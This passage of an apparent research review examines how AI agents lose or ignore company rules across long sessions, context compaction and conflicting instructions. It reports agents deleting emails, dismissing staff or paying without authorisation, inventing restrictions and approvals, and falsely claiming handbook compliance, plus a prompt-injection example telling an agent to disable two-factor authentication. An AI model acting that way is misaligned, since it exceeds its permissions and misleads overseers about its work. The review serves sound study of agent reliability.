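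Claude's result looks very stable only because the model always stopped early. He et al. warn that testers can mistake this for reliability. Stopping early also makes persistence harder to test, because a model that stops after two sections can't break a rule in section 80. Testers need to count missing sections separately from sections that break a rule.

The same researchers developed a remedy that changes the probabilities of certain tokens as the model writes, to discourage known failures such as stopping early. It raised a small model's average answer length by 148% and reduced the variation by 69%. Both commercial models above date from 2024, and current ones can write far longer answers. Nobody has shown how well current models keep a standing rule through a 20,000-word answer.

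### Restating rules during a session

Restating a rule shortly before it applies has the best support of any remedy for decay. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested this on 103 tasks involving email, files, finance and similar work. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies. After a long, unrelated conversation, the user asks it to resume.

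The researchers varied the length of the conversation and whether the user repeated the rule at the end. The table shows how often an agent completed the task but broke the rule. It leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which could not do most of the tasks.

| Model | Short history, rule restated | Short, not restated | Long, restated | Long, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
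| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

With a short history, GPT-5.5 followed the rule equally well whether or not the user repeated it, so it evidently treated the rule as still in force. With a long history, it broke the unrepeated rule about twelve times as often as the repeated one. The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, a length at which recent models recall facts almost perfectly. But they also had 56 to 160 turns, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of turns from that of tokens either.

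Users won't repeat every rule, so software has to find the one that applies. Shen and colleagues built a system in which a language model records each rule along with the kind of task and action it covers. When a later task matches, the system adds the rule to the new request. On Qwen3.5-4B, this cut unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3%, compared with 28.0% for a general prompt reminder and 16.5% for retrieving three old messages by keyword.

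The full system also checks each action before the agent carries it out. With both parts, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. The check matters because even a small risk of a violation in each action adds up over many actions.

#### Six remedies after a violation

Robinette and colleagues compared six ways to get a model to follow a rule again after breaking it. They placed one rule-breaking answer five turns before the end of an otherwise compliant conversation and measured compliance at the last turn. The table averages the results for 10, 25 and 50 turns.

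| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 46.4% |
| Repeat the rule | 63.3% | 77.6% |
| Explain the mistake and repeat the rule | 63.1% | 77.0% |
| Replace the bad answer with a corrected one | 63.6% | 52.4% |
| Explain, show a corrected answer and repeat the rule | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Summarise the conversation, then repeat the rule | 61.0% | 79.4% |
| Give the rule a fixed share of attention | 41.0% | 83.1% |

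For the larger model, repeating the rule was far more effective than correcting the bad answer, and it added only about 30 tokens each time. The more elaborate explanation sometimes backfired. A message explaining that an answer had used a forbidden word had to repeat the word, and Gemma 7B then used it more often.

The last remedy changes the model itself to compute attention separately for the rule and for the rest of the conversation. When the two results are combined, the rule's result gets a weight of 60%, however long the conversation is. This helped Gemma 2 27B more than any other remedy, which suggests that a lack of attention to the rule was part of that model's problem. Gemma 7B did worse with this change because it often failed to give a proper answer. The "79%" improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative gain, from 46.4% to 83.1%, or 37 percentage points.

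Most of these remedies also require detecting the violation first, which is easy for a forbidden word but much harder for an unauthorised promise. Some do not transfer to other tests. When Shen and colleagues tried the summarising method on Qwen3.5-4B, unsafe completions rose from 31.1% to 35.3%.

#### When and what to restate

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, but doesn't report testing this. The intervals come from the turn at which compliance with the bullet rule falls to 50%, which is much too late for a rule about payments. Qwen's interval also matches only the trials without added tool descriptions. When tool descriptions were added, its compliance was already 10% at turn 5.

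Zhu and Yuan restated rules after violations, which fully restored compliance in 49 of 79 failed cases. Some of the other cases partially recovered, but restating the rule did not help at all in 19% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures. In most of the 79 cases, the model could still state the rule when asked, so the reminder added no missing information.

Automatically restating rules can also make models keep enforcing an old one. Zhu and Yuan tested a method that puts the active rules before each request. When the user had changed a rule but the software's list still contained the old version, the models enforced the old one in 74% of cases. Updating the list reduced this to zero. A company's software therefore has to replace a rule everywhere it restates it when the company changes that rule during a session.

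## Rules lost when the context is summarised

An agent that read the expense rule early in a long session may no longer have it in its context later. When a session outgrows the context window, the software that runs the agent replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary records that the agent has paid 14 invoices and has three left but omits the $5,000 limit, the agent will treat a $5,600 invoice like any other.

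When summarisation removes a rule, the company's records look the same as when a model neglects a rule that is still in its context, but the remedy is different. A reminder to follow the policy can't help if the policy is no longer in the context. To find out which failure occurred, a tester can search the agent's current context for the rule, or put the rule back and see whether the violations stop. HANDBOOK.md provides no evidence about rules lost this way, because its runs were too short to trigger compaction.

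### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how the coding agents Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode do it. The details differ, but the main steps are the same:

1. The software counts the tokens in the context and starts compaction when they pass a threshold. The usual threshold is 90% to 95% of the window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
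2. The software sends the history to a language model, usually the one doing the task, and asks for a summary of the work so far.
3. A new context begins with the system prompt and the summary. Some agents also keep the latest messages.
4. The agent carries on from there. At the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary together with everything since.

Some agents first try something cheaper. OpenCode can delete the results of old tool calls, for example, and Claude Code can shorten large ones.

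A rule in the system prompt normally survives summarisation because the software copies the system prompt into the new context unchanged. A rule from a user's message, or from a handbook that the agent opened as a file, is part of the history and survives only if the summary includes it. Claude Code reduces this risk because, according to Anthropic, it reloads most of the material from the start of the session and re-reads up to five files.

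The full history usually stays on disk, but the agent doesn't work from it. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarising an 800,000-token history afresh for each request would cost about $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take at least 26 minutes. Later summaries therefore build on earlier ones, and a rule that is left out of one is unlikely to return.

The model also has to write the summary before the next request arrives. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) therefore describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need. An approval limit can easily look irrelevant if every invoice so far has been under $1,000. The paper also points out that an agent has little reason to look for information it doesn't know is missing. Claude Code tells the agent that the summary may be out of date and where to find the full transcript.

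### Seven models after one compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how agents handle the same request before and after compaction. Each session had a rule near the start, then routine turns, then a request for something the rule forbade. Five of the nine rules were company policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders. The other four were general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action. The table shows the share of trials with a violation, with 27 trials per figure.

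| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Two models broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never received it. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal. For DeepSeek, however, the difference is 16 violations against 10 in 27 trials, which could be due to chance.

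Violations depended on whether the rule was still in the summary. A judge model found the rule in 90 of 405 compacted contexts, and none of those trials had a violation. In the 315 without the rule, the violation rate was 38%. Some of these contexts came from trials in which Chen had added text to disrupt the summary, but when three judge models scored 81 episodes, the rates were almost the same, at 0% and 40%.

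A further test with GLM-5.1 shows that length did not cause the violations. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of trials when a summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

#### Which rules suffer most

Summarising the context raised violations of the company policies by 50 percentage points on average, but violations of the safety rules by only 6. Models are trained to refuse to disclose social security numbers, so they don't need a reminder. Training doesn't teach them most of the rules in a handbook, such as a particular company's requirement for approval above $100. Violations of that rule rose by 43 points.

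Chen also put the same company policies in different places. Violations did not increase when the policies were in the system message, but rose by 50 points when they were in a user's instruction, 45 when they were in the agent's memory, and 33 when they came from a tool, as a handbook file would.

Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30% figure shouldn't be read as a typical rate. In a separate test, cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23% and raised the violation rate from 7% to 28%, close to the main result. Real summaries are usually longer, but they also have far more to cover than Chen's, which summarised short sessions. When Chen used a standard summarising component called LangMem instead, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%.

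Repeated compaction makes things worse. Violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds.

#### Swapping the summariser

One model can write the summary and another can act on it. Chen had three models write summaries for each other, using only the company policies. The table shows the violation rates, each based on 15 trials.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
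| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seemed immune in the main test because its own summaries kept the rules. When it worked from another model's summary, it broke the rule in more than half of the trials.

The table shows that violations depend on both the summariser and the acting model, although Chen concludes that only the summariser matters. Averaged over the acting models, the violation rate ranges from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summarisers, it ranges from 29% when Claude acts to 55% when DeepSeek does. Without the rule, Claude was apparently more cautious than DeepSeek about the same request. Still, a company that uses a cheap model to write summaries should test that model separately.

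#### Carrying rules over word for word

The simplest remedy is to have the software store the rules separately from the summary and copy them word for word into the new context after each compaction. Chen calls this constraint pinning. It brought violations back to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It also worked when the relevant rule was stored with 15 others.

Agents with a carried-over rule completed 99% of permitted actions, such as a purchase under the limit, compared with 90% when the policy was visible in the original history, so they did not become too cautious.

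Restoring a whole handbook takes more space. The median one in HANDBOOK.md would take up about 1.5% of a million-token window after every compaction. That is manageable, but the agent still has to find and apply the right clause, which is where agents often fail even without compaction. A person or program also has to identify the rules in advance.

### Instructions given during a long session

Companies know where their handbook is and can store it separately, but instructions that a user gives in passing are harder to protect. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told to. It began deleting emails anyway. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explained that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The method had worked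 on a small test inbox. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called relying on that test a "rookie mistake".

This is Yue's own diagnosis, and it may be incomplete. Yue's screenshot shows the agent continuing after new messages such as "Do not do that". Compacting the earlier history would not have removed those messages.

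Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted no emails before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, prompted only by a message such as "continue".

Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 30 sessions, and the instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of them. It therefore deleted emails in about 37% of sessions without the instruction, which is very close to Chen's 38%, and in 8% of sessions with it. When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so restating a rule does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

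#### Five kinds of side constraint

Wang and colleagues call such an instruction a side constraint. It limits how an agent may carry out a task but is not part of the task's goal. They distinguish five kinds:

- Action constraints limit what the agent does, such as deleting emails.
- Information constraints limit what it reveals.
- Process constraints govern how it reaches an answer or decision.
- Preference constraints determine which of several acceptable answers it should choose.
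- Output constraints concern the form of the text.

The researchers wrote three examples of each kind of constraint and inserted them one at a time into 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens, giving 750 instances per condition. They did this for chat, tool use and online research. On average, the compacted context kept 17% of the constraints.

Methods differed widely around that average. Keeping only the five most recent turns lost almost every constraint, because the constraint was in the user's first message. GPT-5.4 mini, tested on longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98% of constraints, depending on the setting. Every method kept process constraints least often. "Ask a manager before paying" is arguably a process constraint, since it governs how the agent decides whether to pay.

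Chat had the lowest retention, but the chat histories are artificial. Each joins about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from one as no longer applying. The researchers therefore collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, along with the unedited record of an agent working on each issue. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints, so the artificial histories can't be the main reason for the losses.

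Constraints survived more often in shorter histories. With tool use, retention was around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the history grew. Compacting earlier might help, but it would also mean compacting more often. Constraints stated later in the history were usually retained more often too. With one summarising prompt, labelling the constraint as important raised retention from 24% to 38%, which is still too low to rely on.

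#### A separate constraint extractor

Wang and colleagues' remedy resembles Chen's, but the software finds the rules itself. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message, picks out any side constraints and adds them to a list. After compaction, the software appends the list to the summary. The researchers measured compliance by asking a model to choose between two actions, one of which broke the constraint.

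| Setting | Constraints in the summary | Constraints in the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

With the summary alone, compliance was only slightly better than guessing. The list raised it above 93% in every setting, and building the list took at most 13 seconds per history.

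However, the extractor would not preserve the rules in a handbook file, because it reads only the user's messages and an agent receives the file as a tool result. Zhu and Yuan also found that models usually enforced an outdated rule if the software kept restating it, so the extractor needs a way to remove constraints from its list when the user withdraws them.

### Why task scores miss the loss

Compaction can remove rules without visibly affecting the agent's work. Salle and colleagues tested compaction on three demanding benchmarks in which agents replicate research papers, rebuild programs from scratch or train small language models. They started compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, but its scores were similar. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were equally stable. Only GPT-5.3-Codex,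 an older model with a smaller window, did clearly worse at the lowest threshold, scoring 0.38 on the research papers compared with about 0.60 at the higher thresholds.

The program-building task has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. These rules appear only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

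| Model | Average number of rules missing | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Some of the increase over time probably comes from the mix of models. At the lowest threshold, Opus compacted its context about 5 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, so the later summaries come mostly from the models that lose the most rules. The evidence for an increase would be stronger if the paper followed each model separately.

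The experiment also doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating, because any cheating in these runs began before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in the summary.

Salle and colleagues give a persuasive explanation for the stable scores. In these benchmarks the goal never changes, no user adds instructions, and the agent saves its work in files, so after compaction it can recover its progress by rereading them. It can't recover a ban on using the internet this way, because the ban leaves no trace in the program. The score counts the tests the program passes, which doesn't depend on whether the agent's context still contains the ban.

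The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code, where the next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. It lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the instructions about what the agent should leave alone.

The overall retention of 81% is much higher than the 28.6% in Wang and colleagues' software issues. Part of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues exclude the goal of the task. Without the requirements for what to build, retention in the real sessions drops to about 74%. Differences in models, summarising prompts and the age of the instructions may explain the rest. The loss rates for working instructions and limits are the most relevant to company policies, and the summary still kept nearly two thirds of those.

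### Permissions and restrictions that nobody gave

A summary can also add rules. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two small open models office and coding tasks with a complete record of which actions needed approval. Each agent wrote a summary partway through, and a fresh copy of the model continued from it. Two AI readers compared suspicious summaries with the record.

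| Unsupported statement | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction that nobody imposed | 1.2% of summaries | 2.4% |
| Permission that nobody gave | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a program had flagged. Human readers who checked a sample also found more errors than the AI readers did.

Summaries rarely contain false permissions, but these errors can be serious. In one task, a colleague approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. Across two sets of such cases, agents acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs. This fell to 7 when Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral text, and to zero when Chu gave the agents the full history. In a later set, removing the sentences helped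 less, lowering the number from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

Invented restrictions mostly waste time, as when an agent asks a manager to approve a $40 lunch. Removing them had little reliable effect. In Chu's preplanned test, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the summary unchanged, and in 119 with the invented restriction removed. Many of these restrictions began when an agent requested approval for the wrong document and the system rejected the request. The summary then turned the rejection into a general need for approval. Deleting that sentence still left the agent without the name of the right document. When Chu wrote in what was actually allowed, the number of runs with a confirmation request fell to 43.

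A small change to the system prompt prevented most invented restrictions. Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" with one saying that only the rules or the user's request can create a need for approval. On new tasks, this cut the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The new sentence is safe only where the written rules are complete, because it could discourage agents from asking about unwritten approval requirements.

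Larger models make similar errors. Chu cites OpenAI reports on summaries that two of the company's models wrote during training. OpenAI's checks flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's.

Even if the handbook is carried over word for word, the agent's summary could still wrongly record the $5,600 invoice as approved, because the handbook states who may approve a payment but not whether a manager has approved this one. The payment software could check the manager's latest reply before releasing the money, instead of relying on the summary.

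## Rules the model knows and still breaks

An agent can open the handbook, quote the $5,000 expense rule in its reasoning, and still pay a $5,600 invoice because the sender calls it urgent. The agent has found the rule but gives it too little priority when something else in the context points to a different action. Repeating the rule may not help an agent that has already quoted it.

To show that an agent broke a rule because it gave something else priority, a tester needs evidence that the agent had recalled the rule by the time it acted. The best evidence is the agent's reasoning and tool calls just before the action. Asking the agent afterwards gives weaker evidence, because the question itself can prompt it to recall the rule.

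In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B system prompts and user messages with conflicting rules about format, wording or style. The model usually followed the user. The researchers raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% by changing its internal activations, without changing the text. The model had evidently encoded many of the rules it normally broke. This part of the study covered only one model and four conflicts.

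### Which instruction should win

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has six levels, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
2. System: further rules that only OpenAI can set
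3. Developer: instructions from the business that builds on the model
4. User: instructions from the person using it
5. Guideline: defaults that the context can override
6. No authority: tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages

Within a level, a later message overrides an earlier one. Tool results rank lowest to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file for an agent to read.

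A policy document's authority depends on how it reaches the model. It has the developer's authority in the system prompt and the user's authority if a user pastes it into a message. If the agent opens it as a file, it arrives as a tool result and has no authority unless the agent has a higher-ranking instruction to follow it.

Requests in HANDBOOK.md usually tell the agent to follow the handbook, for example by asking it to handle the day's unread emails according to the handbook. But such a request also asks the agent to act on the emails, and both the emails and the handbook are tool results. If an email from a vice president contradicts a clause in the handbook, levels of authority alone don't determine which one the agent should follow. The agent has to infer from the words "according to the handbook" that the handbook limits what it may do for the sender.

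An agent can't treat every line of a policy file as binding, even when a user has told it to follow the file. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The assistant should stop and ask the user to confirm. An agent that checks instructions in this way may sometimes question a company rule that is genuine but unusual.

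### How well models follow the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between sources of different rank. Compliance with the higher-ranking source ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. It averaged 84.6% when a user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when a tool result contradicted the user. The two groups of tests covered partly different kinds of rules, so the gap may not be due to rank alone. The tool results contained planted instructions, whereas the emails in HANDBOOK.md come from colleagues and mostly deserve a response.

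A system prompt outranks a tool result, but it also comes earlier and usually has a label such as "operator policy". In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these three features separately while keeping the wording of each instruction the same. They gave 14 open models short conflicting instructions, such as two naming styles for the same data field, and scored almost 1.9 million replies with a program.

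When a policy line at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model usually followed the later line. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models usually followed the policy line when they acted at all. On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy line less often when it was in the system message than when it was labelled text in an ordinary user message, even though the system message officially ranks higher. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

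Laddha and colleagues found that when one message contained two conflicting one-line instructions, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. Models might show the same bias when a handbook contains two contradictory rules, but the study did not test long documents. Using a keyword count, the researchers also found that fewer than 3% of replies to pairs of conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a company could not rely on these models to report one.

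### Four failures with company handbooks

Panavas and colleagues read failed runs from HANDBOOK.md and sorted most of the failures into four patterns. They do not say how common each pattern is, and newer models have since outperformed the ones in their examples. But the cases show that models can break rules because of quite different mistakes.

#### A dismissal without authority

The university's handbook forbids dismissing an employee without written authorisation from the HR director or the employee relations specialist. In one task, the vice president of administration, who is neither, emails an order to dismiss someone immediately. The agent should put the request on hold and refer it to someone with authority. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined.

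In one trial at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 searched for written authorisation from the two named people, noted that there was none, and went ahead anyway. To obey a rule, a model must find it, remember it, work out what it requires and act on that conclusion. Only the last step clearly failed here, which makes this trial the paper's best example of misplaced priority. The paper doesn't describe a similar search in the other trials, so the agent may have failed at an earlier step in those.

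#### A self-approved expense

A finance handbook requires a manager's approval, recorded in a particular Slack channel, for any unresolved accounting item over $5,000. In one task, the approval for a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8 found the message and looked up five Slack users to find out who wrote it. In its reasoning, it first suggested that the account was the analyst's, then wrongly concluded that it belonged to Marcus Vance, the finance controller. It cleared the item and told the controller that every item over $5,000 had documented approval.

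The agent misread the result of its check and then acted consistently with that mistake, although Panavas and colleagues describe this as running a check and ignoring the result. If Vance had written the message, clearing the item would have been correct. The agent failed to work out how the rule applied, so giving the rule more priority would probably not have helped. The mistake let the agent finish the job, so pressure to complete the task may have played a part, but a single run isn't enough to tell.

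#### A laboratory result that the agent never opened

A pharmacy's handbook requires laboratory results from the past six months before the agent may ask an insurer to approve a treatment. If a result is too old, the agent must put the case on hold. One patient's result was dated 29 September 2025, and the task took place on 30 March 2026, one day past the limit. The date was in the file's name, but Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file and stated in its final report that it had strictly complied with the handbook.

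This case is harder to classify. The agent never got the date it needed to apply the rule, so it can't have worked out the answer properly. But it may have skipped the check because it missed the rule, forgot it, or assumed the result was recent. A tester could distinguish these explanations by pausing the agent just before it submits and asking how old a result is allowed to be. A correct answer would suggest that the agent knew the rule but failed to apply it.

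#### Reports that claim compliance

In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. GPT-5.5 described an unauthorised dismissal as completing required steps.

These reports are separate from failures in the four abilities, because the agent had already broken the rule when it wrote them. Opus 4.8's message to the controller repeated a mistake that the agent apparently believed, but GPT-5.5 had seen that the authorisation was missing, at least in the trial with the search. Either way, a company that wants to know whether an agent obeyed a rule has to check the agent's actions instead of its summary.

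### Does a policy lose influence with distance?

Panavas and colleagues conclude that current models treat a handbook as one more retrieved source "whose influence decays with distance". They mean that the handbook has less influence as turns and tool calls accumulate and as the environment introduces competing signals.

The dismissal case fits the first half of this explanation, since the agent weighed an email against the handbook and followed the email. The claim about distance has much less support, because the experiment never varied the number of steps between reading a rule and needing it. The agent in the dismissal case searched for the two authorised people by name, so it was still using the clause shortly before it broke the rule. The agent in the expense case also remembered the approval rule but got a person's identity wrong. Only the unopened laboratory result could easily be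 a case of fading influence, and it has other possible explanations. The paper's abstract lists losing details of rules over long runs among the typical failures, but none of the four patterns includes an example.

Some handbook failures may still occur because a rule's influence fades after the agent reads it. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, restating a rule after a long conversation prevented most of GPT-5.5's violations. A direct test on HANDBOOK.md would give the agent the vice president's order either 5 or 50 tool calls after it read the clause. A third version would repeat the clause beside the order. If the agent still dismissed the employee in that version, distance from the clause could not be the main cause.

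### Outdated instruction files

A coding agent can notice a conflict, describe it accurately and still follow the wrong source. Developers give these agents project rules in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which often becomes outdated as the code changes. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) cites a survey of 356 code repositories that found possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23% of them.

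Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify the "print" command for status messages when the code used a logging system. They had two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol), add a feature to each project. Each feature required four or five choices between the file's old convention and the code's current one.

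In half of the 320 runs, the user's instruction file included an extra sentence instructing the agent to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each conflict. The table shows the share of choices that followed the code.

| Agent | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Both | 4.2% | 91.4% |

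Without the sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the outdated file. In one reply, it said the existing modules were the ones that broke the rules. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it changed working modules to fit the outdated file, which broke the project's original tests in 17 cases. With the sentence, both agents reported the conflicts in every run and neither rewrote existing code.

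Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy. Claude Code and Codex CLI insert the file into a user message, so it arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as a tool result. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from others. They never delivered the same file as a tool result, and agents might also be more likely to follow a convention that the file states outright than one they have to infer from code. A direct order to follow the code would work under either explanation.

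The sentence also didn't make the agents better at judging which source was right. The file was the outdated source in every project. If a team had written a new rule but hadn't yet converted its old code, the same sentence would lead the agent to follow the old convention.

A company could add a similar sentence to the system prompt for its handbook, saying that approval rules outrank any email, whoever sent it. This is easy to try, but the coding result may not carry over, because both coding conventions let the agent finish its task, while an approval rule often requires it to stop. Models also don't always follow stated priorities. When Laddha and colleagues numbered instructions by priority and told models that the lower number wins, no model complied in as many as 95% of its replies, even with only two priority levels.

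### Program checks on actions

A company can also enforce its most important rules outside the model, with a program that inspects each action and blocks any that breaks a rule. For the expense rule, the payment system would refuse any amount over $5,000 unless its records contained a manager's approval. The check works even if the agent has overlooked the rule, lost it in a summary or ignored it.

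Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, developed a method at IBM for producing such checks from a written policy:

1. A language model links each statement in the policy to the tool it governs, and writes examples of permitted and forbidden uses. A person can correct the result.
2. A language model writes the code for each check and revises it until it passes tests based on the examples, or until it runs out of attempts.
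3. While the agent works, the check runs before each tool call. If the call breaks a rule, the check blocks it and returns an explanation.

The researchers tested this on 22 airline tasks from τ-bench in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The single-attempt success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all ten attempts rose from 5 to 11. Showing the agent the whole policy again before each action raised that number only to 6.

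In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four checks by hand for the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Without the checks, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database wrong while no tool reported an error. The checks raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

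Most of GPT-4o mini's gain came from a check on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly. The check on free baggage, the rule Claude Sonnet 4 misapplied in the τ-bench conversation described earlier, blocked 42 changes, 40 of them correctly. A nested rule can still be misunderstood when it is written as code.

The agent may also fail to finish a task even when the check is correct. In one task, it kept running into the same check and failed all five attempts. Checks added nothing in the shop tasks, where the tools already refused forbidden actions.

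Language models can also write usable checks. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned an airline policy into 16 rules in one step. No action that broke these rules got through in 100 runs. However, the researchers used the same rules to detect violations, so this does not show that the rules captured the whole policy. More usefully, the rules blocked none of 49 actions known to be correct.

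Similar checks could have prevented much of the harm in the handbook cases. A program can calculate the age of a laboratory result if the date is in the records, and it can compare the account that approved an expense with the account that incurred it. It can also look for a message from one of the two people who may authorise a dismissal, but deciding whether the message gives permission is harder.

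#### Rules that resist translation

Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the requested action and the company's data. This excludes rules that require legal interpretation, human judgement or resolving an ambiguity, such as "Offer a goodwill payment if the customer has suffered serious inconvenience", because no database field records whether an inconvenience was serious.

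Rules about what a customer has said are also difficult. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), one earlier system searched messages for listed keywords, which fails when a customer uses different words. *PolicyGuard* instead has a second language model read the conversation before each tool call. This can handle paraphrases, but it brings back the risk of a model misjudging the rule. *NOMOS* (2026) rebuilt the method and found that it also increased the average running time by 74%.

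A check that inspects one action at a time can miss other violations:

- It never runs if the agent omits a required action, such as telling a manager that an invoice is on hold. *PolicyGuide* (2026) therefore tracks the whole procedure and guides the agent through each required step. This raised the rate at which tasks succeeded in all four attempts by 20 points on average.
- It can approve a series of actions that break the policy together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes several types, including violations that only appear in a running total. Two $2,800 invoices from the same supplier would each pass a $5,000 check unless the program added them up.

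Stricter checks can also stop legitimate work. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) compared five sets of rules in 225 runs with deliberately introduced faults and misuse. Moving from the loosest set to the strictest raised the share of violations prevented from 0% to 68%, but reduced the share of tasks completed from 36% to 7%.

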